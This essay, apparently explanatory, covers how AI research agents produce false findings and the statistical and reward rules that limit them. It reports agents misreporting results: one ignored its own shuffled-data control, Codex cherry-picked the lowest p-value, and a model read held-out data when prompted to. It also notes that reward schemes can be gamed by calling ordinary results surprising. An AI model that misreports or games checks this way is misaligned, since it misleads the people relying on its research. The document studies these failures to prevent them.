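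The experimenter starts with a real table, such as the hospital's, and keeps its column names and the typical values in each column. A program then generates new patients whose outcomes follow rules the experimenter has chosen, for example that a painkiller raises cholesterol only in women over 50. The agent receives the generated table but not the rules, and the experimenter compares each finding it reports with the rules.

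*Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 351 planted effects in 15 tables of one to ten million rows. Some columns are decoys, which correlate with the outcome but do not affect it. An evaluation program checks a finding by changing the relevant variable in the hidden model and measuring the effect on the outcome, so a correct finding counts even if nobody planted it.

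Only 21% of AutoDiscovery's findings passed, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 47% for HypAgent, the researchers' own system. All three used the same language model, which scored 18% when it couldn't run code. The scoring is strict, since a finding fails if its effect size is off by more than 10%. The data had at least a million rows, so few of the failures are likely to be chance patterns. The researchers suggest that AutoDiscovery's pursuit of surprise may help explain its score. But the systems differ in many other ways, and their overall scores can't show whether AutoDiscovery's most surprising findings were worse than the rest.

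A good test also includes weak effects and absent ones. Weak effects reveal what a cautious system misses, which matters because a system can have few false findings by finding almost nothing. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) generates practice problems with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, and adds missing and invalid values to the data. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure that looks for the kinds of question a language model often gets wrong. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions and a planted pattern that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, the procedure confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time.

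A test with planted data can measure the agent's false-positive rate and power at each level of surprise, but not the prior probability that a surprising hypothesis is true, because the experimenter decides how many are true. If half of them are true, surprising findings will look reliable. It is safer to put the measured false-positive rate and power into the false-share formula with a realistic prior. For example, if the agent accepts 10% of the false surprising hypotheses and detects 80% of the true ones, and the prior is 1 in 20, about 70% of its surprising findings will be false.

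### Running the whole search on shuffled data

A negative control is a run of the whole procedure on data where the effect is known to be absent. The hospital can make such data by shuffling the outcomes, so that each patient's record shows someone else's blood tests and illnesses. Age, diet and prescriptions are still correlated with one another as before, but they can predict the outcomes only by chance. The agent then proposes hypotheses, chooses analyses and ranks the results as it normally would. Every link it reports between age, diet or prescriptions and the outcomes is false.

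The average number of findings from several shuffled runs, divided by the number from the real run, gives an estimate of the share of findings that are false. In the running example, a shuffled run produces about 50 findings and the real run produces 256, so the estimate is 20%. The true figure is 14%, lower than the estimate because shuffling makes all 1,000 hypotheses false, but only 725 actually were. The estimate is much closer for the surprising hypotheses, at 25 out of 44, or 57%, compared with a true figure of 54%, because nearly all of them were already false.

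This calculation does not work if the researcher always reads the top ten, because a shuffled run also has a top ten. The researcher should instead count how often the best result from a shuffled run scores as high as the best real one. Doing this reliably takes many shuffles. Repantis and colleagues used shuffled candidates to set their procedure's reporting threshold, then tested the whole procedure on data with no real patterns. In one setting, the procedure reported at least one false pattern 8.4% of the time with 100 shuffled candidates and 3.7% of the time with 1,000.

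In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) applied a negative control to OpenAI's Codex. They gave it 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Codex answered each question 100 times on the real data and 100 times after they shuffled every column. They also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names.

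On five datasets, Codex's answers on the real data leaned towards yes and differed clearly from its answers on shuffled data. On another five, including one about hurricane names, its answers leaned towards no. On the last, about student-to-teacher ratios, they leaned slightly towards yes but overlapped too much with the answers on shuffled data. Yet a user who ran Codex only once could have got a yes on any of the 11 datasets. When Codex reported a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misinterpreted statistical significance or relied on whichever of several tests gave the lowest p-value.

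An agent can also run a control and ignore it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether adding embeddings (numerical representations of data) made a difference. Shuffled embeddings produced changes as large as the real embeddings did. The agent still presented the effect in its draft abstract, without applying a rule it had written before seeing the results. It withdrew the claim after a reviewer objected.

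Shuffling cannot detect every kind of error. It would remove the link between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republican speakers, as well as a false link that arose because software recorded missing sleep data as zero hours. A negative control would therefore count neither as a false finding, although both are misleading in the real data.

### Phantom evidence

A control that leaves out the selection step can make weak evidence look strong. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they really have. The size of this gap depends on how often a convincing result appears when the claim is false.

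In the earlier example of pictures reconstructed from brain activity, a picture's realism multiplies the odds that it is genuine by only about 1.06, compared with about 90 for picking out the true image from 100 candidates. A realistic picture may still impress a viewer who thinks the program has found one picture among millions of possible ones.

Even a matching test can mislead if it measures similarity the same way as the program that made the picture. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe reconstructions that matched the right image in about 75% of pairs on such a test, where guessing would give 50%. The same reconstructions did little better than chance on an independent measure.

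Kamitani and Shirakawa also show how much selection weakens the evidence from a convincing result. If a genuine result looks convincing 90% of the time and a spurious one looks convincing once in 50 analyses, one convincing result multiplies the odds that the claim is genuine by 45. If the researcher runs 20 independent analyses and shows the best, a spurious claim looks convincing 33% of the time, and the multiplier falls to 2.7. Someone who assumed that a spurious result would look convincing only once in a million analyses would have used a multiplier of 900,000.

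If a surprising claim has a prior probability of 1 in 20, multiplying its odds by 45 gives a 70% chance that it is true, while multiplying them by 2.7 gives only 12%. A researcher who shuffles the data but reruns only the reported analysis will measure the false positive rate of that single analysis, 1 in 50, and arrive at 70%. To get the correct 12%, the researcher has to run all 20 analyses on the shuffled data and pick the best one in the same way as before.

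### Checking a random sample

A random audit measures errors in real findings, including some that shuffling misses. The agent stores everything it reports. An auditor draws one random sample from all the findings and another from those that people selected, then mixes the two. The checkers do not know which sample each finding came from. Comparing the share of false findings in the two samples shows how much selection has raised it, even if nobody's pay depends on the result.

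An audit needs fewer findings when the two groups differ more in their share of false findings. With 80% power at a 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 21 findings in each group to distinguish a share of 14% from one of 54%. Distinguishing 14% from 24% takes about 240 in each group. The agent in the example reports only 44 surprising findings per run, so the larger audit would have to combine several runs.

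These numbers assume that every check gives the right answer. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a study of agents that look for patterns in how other AI models behave, considers counting a finding as true if it passes a further test with a threshold of 1 in 20. It warns that this can miss small effects. If such a test has 80% power, then

share that fail = 0.95 × false share + 0.20 × (1 − false share)

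When 14% of findings are false, about 31% fail, and when 54% are false, about 61% fail. An auditor who treats every failure as a false finding will overstate the problem, especially in the more reliable group. The formula corrects this, but the two groups are now harder to tell apart, so the small audit needs about 42 findings per group instead of 21, and the large one needs about 630 instead of 240.

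The checker should test the specific finding the agent reported, using the same analysis on new data. Letting the agent search the new data from scratch isn't a substitute. Biau (2026) proved in *The Random Analyst* that separate searches can keep producing similar wrong answers even when every available analysis is unbiased. Suppose an agent searches data from two hospitals and reports the highest of 1,000 independent estimates at each, when every true effect is zero. It will report an effect of about 3.2 standard errors at each hospital, usually for different hypotheses. The two reports seem to agree on how large the effects are, but retesting the first hospital's reported hypothesis on the second hospital's data would give an estimate of zero on average.

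New data will not expose an error that both hospitals share, such as the same software fault. An audit also needs a complete list of findings to sample from. Most of the research systems Ding and colleagues examined do not release their logs, although 67% disclose how they selected results.

### The m-value

The m-value that Miao and colleagues proposed is the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. For a reported result t, such as an effect size or a z-statistic, the two-sided version is

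m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce such an extreme result if the same analysis were run on new data, while an m-value measures how often a different choice of analysis would produce one from the same data. If an agent reports the strongest of 100 analyses linking poor sleep to colds, the p-value may be tiny because the calculation ignores the other 99. The m-value will also be small, because few of the other analyses produce a result nearly as strong.

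To estimate m-values for the question about immigration and welfare, Miao and colleagues used agents with opposing beliefs and agents with no assigned belief. For about $100, the agents produced more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses could support either a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. The range of estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own confidence interval.

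Miao and colleagues then compared the human teams' analyses with this collection. If the teams had chosen at random from the same range, 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant results. The excess suggests selective reporting, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, which could also make them look unusual.

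An m-value depends on which analyses people accept as defensible and how often the agents try each one. Miao and colleagues built a second collection with a different model and agent, and it agreed with the first on 93% of the judgements about whether a human analysis had an m-value below 0.05. This suggests that the choice of agent has little effect, but both agents could make the same mistake. For example, if most analyses fail to adjust for age, the few that correctly adjust for it may get a small m-value.

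A large m-value doesn't prove that a finding is true either. Every analysis may share the error in the hospital's sleep data, and nearly every analysis will show a chance pattern such as the strong bones of the March patients. The m-value also doesn't account for the other 999 hypotheses the agent tested, because it covers only one question at a time.

### Has anyone checked AI findings by level of surprise?

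No published study seems to have ranked a research agent's findings by surprise and then measured the false share at each level. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports results for surprising findings. A language model proposed 601 relationships that were not on a list of known ones, and 68 of them (11%) held up. Even among the 103 that had passed a first check on the training data, only 34 (33%) held up. Without a similar check of expected relationships, nobody can tell how much of this failure rate was due to surprise. The model's probabilities for its own hypotheses were also a poor guide. They scored 0.30 on a standard measure of forecasting error, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

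Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, came closest. They asked language models for claims about how changes to a neural network's design or settings affect its performance. Existing tables record the results for every combination, so Yang and Shi could check each claim exactly. Other language models had already estimated the probability of every possible claim without seeing the tables. After adjusting those estimates for accuracy, Yang and Shi gave each set of claims a score:

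score = number of true claims − sum of their estimated probabilities, true and false claims alike

A true claim with an estimated probability of 20% adds 0.8, and a false one subtracts 0.2.

When a system was tuned to score well with an AI judge of novelty and quality, the judge's ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. Another system drafted 30 claims and kept ten. It was told to choose those it believed but expected other models to doubt. With Claude Sonnet on one of the two sets of tables, 83% of its claims were true, compared with 79% when the model simply wrote ten. Its score also rose by 1.77. Selecting for surprise therefore need not increase errors if the selection also favours truth. However, the gain came mostly from about ten recurring claims, and separate tests did not confirm that the model was choosing claims it believed.

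Yang and Shi's study also shows how a poor measure of surprise can produce a false result. At first, they asked the models only whether an effect would be higher. By that measure, running cheap experiments first seemed to help Claude models find surprising truths. The gain disappeared when the models could answer "higher", "lower" or "no consistent difference".

Yang and Shi's score combines all levels of surprise, and it measures what surprises language models, which may not surprise experts. A direct study could use several pairs of hospitals, with the agent searching the records of one hospital in each pair and storing everything it tried. For each hypothesis, specialists who had not seen the results would estimate the probability of a positive effect, a negative effect and no meaningful effect. They would need to know what the agent had already established, or they might count one discovery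 several times.

The researchers would draw random samples from the most and least surprising findings and add the findings that people had selected to read. They would test all of these at the second hospital, using analyses fixed in advance. About 165 findings per group would be enough to detect, with 80% power, a difference between 14% and 34% of findings being false. A run the size of the hospital example produces 44 surprising findings, so the test would need about four such runs, or more if many findings repeat one another. The researchers should also retest a sample of the effects that the agent reported as absent, because a surprising null result can be wrong too.

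In the running example, the predicted false shares are about 6% and 54%. If the two measured shares were similar to each other, selecting for surprise would be much less dangerous than the theory predicts, at least for that agent and kind of data.

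## Which rules of analysis keep a search from producing false findings?

The simplest rule is to retest each finding on data the search did not use. In the example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, retesting the roughly 44 surprising findings cuts the share that are false from 54% to 7%, but the hospital also discards four of the 20 true ones.

This assumes the hospital has plenty of extra patients. If it has to split its 20,000 records, half for searching and half for checking, the power of each test drops from 80% to about 51%. Only about six of the 25 true surprising effects then pass both tests, and about 16% of the findings that pass are false. A single test on all the records, with a threshold of 1 in 400, lets through just as many false findings (1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400) but detects about ten of the true effects.

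Holding data back is still worth the drawbacks when nobody can count how much the agent searched. The threshold of 1 in 400 limits false hypotheses to that rate only if the agent ran one planned analysis per hypothesis. But one planned test on held-out patients passes only one false hypothesis in 20, however many analyses the agent tried first.

### How genetics reduced its false positives

In the 1990s, geneticists usually picked a gene that seemed relevant to a disease and compared a few hundred patients with healthy people. In *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002), Hirschhorn and colleagues counted 166 reported links that researchers had studied at least three times, and found that only six had replicated consistently.

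Cheaper genotyping then let researchers test hundreds of thousands of variants at once, which could have made the problem much worse, so they adopted a p-value threshold of about 1 in 20 million. The human genome has roughly a million independent common variants, so at that threshold a scan of all of them has about a 1 in 20 chance of producing even one false positive. Journals also came to expect replication in a separate group of people. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium compared about 14,000 patients with seven different diseases to 3,000 shared controls. It reported 24 strong association signals, using a threshold ten times looser than the later standard, and judged from the replications done by then that almost all were genuine.

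The false-share formula shows why this worked. In Ioannidis's schizophrenia example, a variant that passed a threshold of 1 in 20 had about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real. If it passes a threshold of 1 in 20 million with the same 60% power, the odds are about 1,200 to 1 that it is real. Keeping that power at the stricter threshold takes six to seven times as many people, so geneticists had to pool their samples.

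Later studies failed to confirm many of the older findings. In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression Across Multiple Large Samples*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 well-studied depression genes in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

### Controlling the false share

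A threshold strict enough to prevent almost all false positives also misses many real effects. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg instead proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole study.

Suppose the agent tests five hypotheses, and the hospital wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. The rule is to sort the p-values and try each one as a cut-off. If all five hypotheses were false, a cut-off of 0.028 would produce 5 × 0.028, or 0.14 false positives on average. Three p-values are at or below 0.028, so the estimated false share of those three findings is 0.14/3, or 4.7%.

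| Findings reported | Highest p-value included | Expected false positives | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.14 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.225 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.600 | 3.0 | 60% |

The rule is to report the longest list with an estimate of 5% or less, which here has three findings. The usual threshold of 1 in 20 would have given four, and dividing that threshold by the number of tests, a common correction, would have given one.

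The guarantee covers the whole list, so it may not hold for surprising findings selected from the list afterwards. In the hospital's run of 1,000 hypotheses, the rule would set a cut-off of about 1 in 125 and report about 160 findings. Only 3.6% of these would be false, because many of them are expected findings, which are reliable, but about 21% of the surprising ones would be false. The hospital could apply the rule separately to the 500 surprising hypotheses, as long as it decides which are surprising before it sees the results. The cut-off would then be about 1 in 1,300, and fewer than 5% of the surprising findings would be false, but the agent would detect only about seven of the 25 true effects.

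### When the tests keep coming

Benjamini and Hochberg's rule needs all the p-values at once, whereas an agent may run for months and need a decision after each test. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses an online method called LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back:

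threshold for test t = γₜW₀ + (q − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over earlier discoveries at times s)

Here q is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are fractions that shrink over time and add up to no more than 1.

Sargsyan gives an example with a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%. The threshold for the first test is 0.00027, and its p-value of 0.00009 passes. This discovery raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, would pass a threshold of 0.05 but fails here, and the threshold drops to 0.00057. The third p-value, 0.00001, passes.

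The fractions add up to no more than 1, so the thresholds add up to no more than 5% of the number of discoveries (or 5% of one discovery, if there are none). A false hypothesis passes with a probability equal to its threshold, so the expected number of false findings stays within the same limit.

In Sargsyan's simulations of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true, 41% of the findings were false when the significance threshold was fixed at 1 in 20. LORD reduced this share to 1.1%, but it also lowered power from 64% to 29%, so it found about 58 of the true hypotheses instead of 128. LORD was much stricter than its target of 5% false findings required because its thresholds shrink during long runs without a discovery.

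An agent could also gain budget from easy discoveries. If it confirms 50 things that every doctor knows, each confirmation loosens the threshold for later tests, including tests of wild guesses. The share of false findings in the whole list would still be within the limit, but the errors would be concentrated among the findings that people most want to read.

### Treating evidence as a bet

An agent may also run several tests of one hypothesis and decide after each whether to continue. Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes ordinary p-values misleading, a problem that e-values avoid.

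Suppose you start with $1 and bet against the claim that a drug has no effect. If the drug really has no effect, the bet is fair or worse, so you end up with at most $1 on average. The e-value is the amount you end up with. If you then put all your money into another bet on new data, the e-values multiply. If the drug has no effect, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 1 in 10, no matter when you decide to stop.

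Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used this idea in an agent called POPPER. One language-model agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, a second model checks that the consequence is relevant, and another agent runs the test. The agent that designs the tests sees the names of the tables and columns but not the data in them. POPPER converts each p-value with the formula

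e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 1 halves the money, and a p-value of 0.0088 multiplies it by about 5.3.

In one run, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune protein. The first test had a p-value of 1, which reduced the starting $1 to $0.50, and the second raised the total to $2.67. The third test produced no result, which apparently halved the total, judging by the published final figure. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to $30.78, above the $10 needed for an error limit of 10%.

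Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of three datasets so that every hypothesis was false. POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the hypotheses, close to the 10% limit. When they replaced the e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, it accepted 17% to 31%. Without the relevance check, it accepted 13% to 34%. Its power on real data was between 58% and 64%. In a small comparison, it made about as many errors as nine human specialists and worked almost ten times as fast.

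The guarantee depends on the agent producing valid p-values from relevant tests. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 23% of the false hypotheses in one collection and 78% in another. Among the POPPER failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value (36%).

Even with valid p-values, POPPER would need another rule to decide which findings to report. If it tested the 500 surprising hypotheses with a 10% error rate and 64% power, it would accept about 48 false ones and 16 true ones, so 75% of its findings would be false.

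Benjamini and Hochberg's rule has a version for e-values. To report k findings out of K hypotheses with a false discovery rate of at most q, each finding must have an e-value of at least K/(qk). With 1,000 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 10,000, but ten findings need only 1,000 each. The limit holds however the hypotheses are related, which is useful when an agent tests many overlapping groups of patients.

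*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* reports that when language models searched for patterns in other models' behaviour without a rule to control false discoveries, between 40% and 95% of their findings were false. Adding the e-value rule reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

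### Can an agent use the same held-out data repeatedly?

Held-out data lose their value if the agent can keep consulting them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who searched 10,000 records and had another 10,000 held out. Each record contained 10,000 random variables with no connection to the yes-or-no outcome, so no program could be expected to predict the outcome correctly more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the outcome in both sets and combined the best 500 into a program. It was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out data, because those data had helped to choose the variables.

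Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When an agent asks how accurate a prediction rule is, Thresholdout compares the rule's accuracy on the search data and on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the search figure, so the agent learns almost nothing new about the held-out patients. If they disagree, it returns the held-out figure plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

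To guarantee answers accurate to within five percentage points on 1,000 questions, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 69 million held-out records, even if the agent overfits fewer than ten times and the hospital accepts a 5% chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with much looser ones. But a hospital that uses looser settings is relying on experiments instead of the proof.

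Repeated use has done less damage to machine learning benchmarks than this theory might suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image collections that researchers had been reusing for years. Programs scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test, the gains should have been smaller on the new one. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarises a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little overfitting.

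More recent work supports this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of searches for a program's best settings. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings by their test scores. This inflated the scores on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking of the models barely changed as long as all of them had the same advantage. A model can still gain unfairly if it is the only one tuned this way. Fregonara and colleagues cite one that climbed into the top ranks of a drug-research leaderboard.

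These results are only partly reassuring for research agents. Benchmarks typically compare substantially different programs on thousands of test items, so the real differences are larger than the noise. Fregonara and colleagues point out that choosing by score works only under this condition. But when an agent searches small groups of patients for rare effects, most of its candidates have no real effect, and which one looks best depends on noise.

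### Lock Before Reveal

Sometimes an agent can learn from every result and still produce a valid estimate. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* proposes a rule for this, Lock Before Reveal, for randomised experiments in which the agent searches for facts about participants to adjust for.

The experiment releases its data in batches, and each round has four steps:

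1. The agent proposes new adjustments, based on earlier batches.
2. The program fixes the analysis of the next batch, along with the proposed alternatives.
3. It reveals the batch and permanently records the result of the fixed analysis.
4. It checks which proposals would have predicted the new outcomes better and adds those to the analysis of later batches.

The outcomes of a batch can therefore improve the analysis of later batches, but never of that batch itself. This rule brought false positives back to about the level of an analysis with no search.

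The estimate stays unbiased even if the agent's predictions are poor. Suppose a patient's cholesterol would be 190 with a drug and 200 without it, so the true effect is −10. The analysis wrongly predicts 205 with the drug and 201 without it, an effect of +4. A coin toss decides whether the patient gets the drug, so the analysis corrects its prediction by twice the error it observes:

- If the patient gets the drug, the score is 4 + 2 × (190 − 205) = −26.
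- If not, the score is 4 − 2 × (200 − 201) = 6.

The average of −26 and 6 is −10, the true effect. The two possible scores average to the true effect for any prediction made before the coin toss. If the agent could change the prediction after seeing the outcome, it could choose the one that gave the more exciting score, and the errors would no longer cancel. Better predictions bring the two possible scores closer together, which makes the estimate more precise.

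Across 12 language models, the method made confidence intervals 13% to 17% narrower on average than with no adjustment. The typical improvement was equivalent to adding about 40% more participants. The more familiar approach of reserving three of the ten batches for the search made the intervals 2% to 7% wider, because losing that data widened them more than the improved analysis narrowed them.

The guarantee depends on random assignment, which the hospital's old records lack. Doctors do not prescribe a painkiller at random, and the patients who get it may already have higher cholesterol. Fixing the analysis in advance would still stop the agent from choosing a flattering result, but the estimate could be biased anyway. The method also gives a valid interval only at a round chosen in advance. An agent that stops the experiment as soon as the result looks significant needs something like e-values.

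### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration means publicly recording a plan for a study before collecting the data. It offers little protection against false findings when the data come from a language model, because a researcher can try the model privately before registering. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to read doctors' notes and label patients as good or bad sleepers. A researcher could keep rewording the instructions until bad sleepers seemed to catch more colds, then register that wording.

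*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops the method on current models, then registers the exact instructions, settings and statistical analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts. For the models in the study, the median wait was about ten days.

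Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no treatment between the two days, so the second should have been lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models.

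Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated in the review task, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time in the diary task. In the review task, 17 of the 23 false effects disappeared with the next model, as did 32 of the 44 in the diary task. The researchers also preregistered the experiment itself. Seven false effects had appeared with the last model before registration, and six of them disappeared with the first model after it.

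The diary threshold of 53% was lenient, since a model picking days at random would reach it about 31% of the time. Among the false effects, 27% survived the change of model, about what chance would produce. So the protocol seems to have removed the advantage of searching, as intended, but keeping chance errors rare still requires an ordinary significance test, which for 100 pairs would set the threshold at 59%. Only two results reached that level, and neither reached it again with the next model.

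A new model also reads the same notes as the old one. If the bad sleepers in the hospital's records happened to catch more colds that year, every accurate model will find the same pattern. Different models also often make the same mistakes, so the new model's labels may be biased in the same way.

### Rules that the agent cannot skip

An agent may ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions, so Sargsyan put the rules into the software that runs the agent. The agent can propose an analysis, but a separate program runs the statistical test, calculates the LORD threshold and updates the error budget. The agent cannot report a test without going through this program. Each hypothesis also gets its own portion of the held-out data, so an earlier result cannot influence a later check.

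Sargsyan also tested whether an agent could be kept away from the held-out data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs under instructions that rewarded only high accuracy, gave the location of the held-out file and encouraged the model to use any such data it found. With ordinary file access, every working program read the file. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in an environment that did not contain the file, none could. Under ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file, even though it knew the location. Sargsyan had not yet built the restricted environment into the full system.

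Accounting for the number of tests does not help if the p-values are wrong. In one of Sargsyan's examples, the original test treated 30 overlapping samples as independent. It gave three proposed improvements p-values below 0.0001, low enough to pass even LORD's strict thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave those improvements p-values between 0.125 and 1. In simulations with no real difference, this type of faulty test reported a difference 37% of the time instead of 5%.

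The agent could also compare its program with an unreasonably weak alternative, so that almost any change looks like an improvement. The software would run the test correctly and report a real but meaningless difference.

### Errors that survive every rule

Held-out data offer no protection if the agent already knows what is in them. Sargsyan's barrier cannot hide a public dataset that the agent can rebuild from a software library. POPPER's guarantee assumes that the language model's training was independent of the data used in the tests. A model that has read hundreds of papers about a public health survey may propose hypotheses that it has, in effect, already seen confirmed. Retesting them on another part of the survey would then be a less independent test than it appears.

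These rules also don't correct for data that measure the wrong thing. If the hospital's records show who was prescribed a drug but not who took it, even a perfectly controlled search will produce reliable findings only about prescriptions. A researcher who reports them as effects of the drug may be wrong every time, and the p-values won't reveal the error.

Replication can lose most of its benefit when the retest has the same bias as the search. Suppose faults in the hospital's software produce findings in 10% of the analyses that should have found nothing. As in the earlier example with bias, 77% of the surprising findings are then false. If the hospital retests them on held-out patients whose records have the same faults, the software's errors recur, and 74% of the findings that pass are false. The same retest at another hospital without those faults would reduce the false share to 17%.

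## Which rewards favour findings that are both surprising and true?

Even when rules of analysis limit what an agent can report, the reward affects what it tries to find. Suppose the hospital awards 10 points for a surprising finding and 2 for an expected one, and uses the points to pay the agent's developer or to train the agent. In the example with 500 expected and 500 surprising hypotheses, the agent has about 44 surprising findings, 20 of them true, and about 212 expected findings, 200 of them true.

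### Paying on report or on replication

If the hospital rewards the agent as soon as it reports, a surprising finding earns 10 points whether it is true or false. The agent gains nothing by checking, and it forgoes 10 points if it drops a finding that fails a check. AutoDiscovery's reward works the same way.

The hospital could instead pay only for findings that pass a replication, with 80% power and a threshold of 1 in 20. It could also deduct points for each failure. These are the average earnings per finding:

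| Payment rule | True surprising | False surprising | All surprising | All expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On report | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| On replication | 8 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| On replication, minus 2 for a failure | 7.6 | −1.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| On replication, minus 6.7 for a failure | 6.7 | −5.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent stops preferring surprising findings when the penalty reaches about 6.7. At that level, both kinds of finding lose points on average, so the agent does best by reporting nothing.

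Having no penalty is also a mistake. The agent could earn about 438 points instead of 172 by submitting all 500 surprising hypotheses untested. The hospital would then run 500 replications instead of 44, and each would really be a first test. These tests would pass 20 true hypotheses and 24 false ones, so the share of false findings would return to 54%.

A penalty of 2 is enough to prevent this. The agent then loses about one point on average by reporting an untested surprising hypothesis. Checking also becomes slightly worthwhile. A surprising finding that has failed the agent's own retest on new data has about a 16% chance of passing the hospital's replication, so the agent scores a little higher by not reporting it.

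### Why keep some preference for surprise?

The agent also chooses what to test, and surprising hypotheses seldom lead to a finding. If the hospital awards points for findings that replicate and deducts none for those that fail, each surprising hypothesis the agent tests earns 0.34 points on average, and each expected one earns 0.64. An agent that maximised points per test would therefore drop the surprising hypotheses, even though a surprising finding that replicates earns five times as many points as an expected one. The hospital would have to raise the reward for a replicated surprising finding from 10 points to about 19 for both kinds of hypothesis to earn the same average.

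If a hospital rewarded every replicated finding equally, its AI research assistant would mostly produce findings the doctors already knew, so it is worth keeping some extra reward for surprise. But the hospital should give that reward only after the finding has been checked, and people who have not seen the results should decide which hypotheses count as surprising. Otherwise the assistant can earn the extra reward by describing an ordinary result as surprising.

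### Paying for the question

Another approach is to decide the reward before anyone knows the result. Some journals do this with registered reports. Reviewers judge a study's question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect the data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. They can add other analyses if they label them as unplanned. A parapsychology journal used a version of this format from 1976 to 1992. Psychology journals took it up in 2013, and by 2021 more than 300 journals offered it.

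The hospital's agent could submit a question and a plan in the same way, and earn points for how useful the answer would be and how likely the method is to find it. A fluke would then earn no extra points. This rule favours questions whose answers matter whichever way they turn out. Doctors would want to know whether a common painkiller raises cholesterol, even if the answer is no, but hardly anyone needs to know that patients born in March have normal bones. Because the hospital's records already exist, however, its software would have to hide the relevant outcomes from the agent until reviewers had approved the plan.

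Positive results are far less common in registered reports than in standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A complete record of well-chosen studies would be unlikely to find support for 96% of hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, studies with 80% power would find support for only 80% of them. With the same power, one would expect a rate of 44% if about half the hypotheses were true.

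But the two groups of papers also differ in their share of replications. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* reports preliminary data in which 42 of 68 registered reports were replications of earlier work, while none of the standard papers were. The positive rate was 54% for registered reports of original studies and 36% for replications, a difference that could be due to chance. Replications therefore explain at most part of the gap in positive rates between the two groups.

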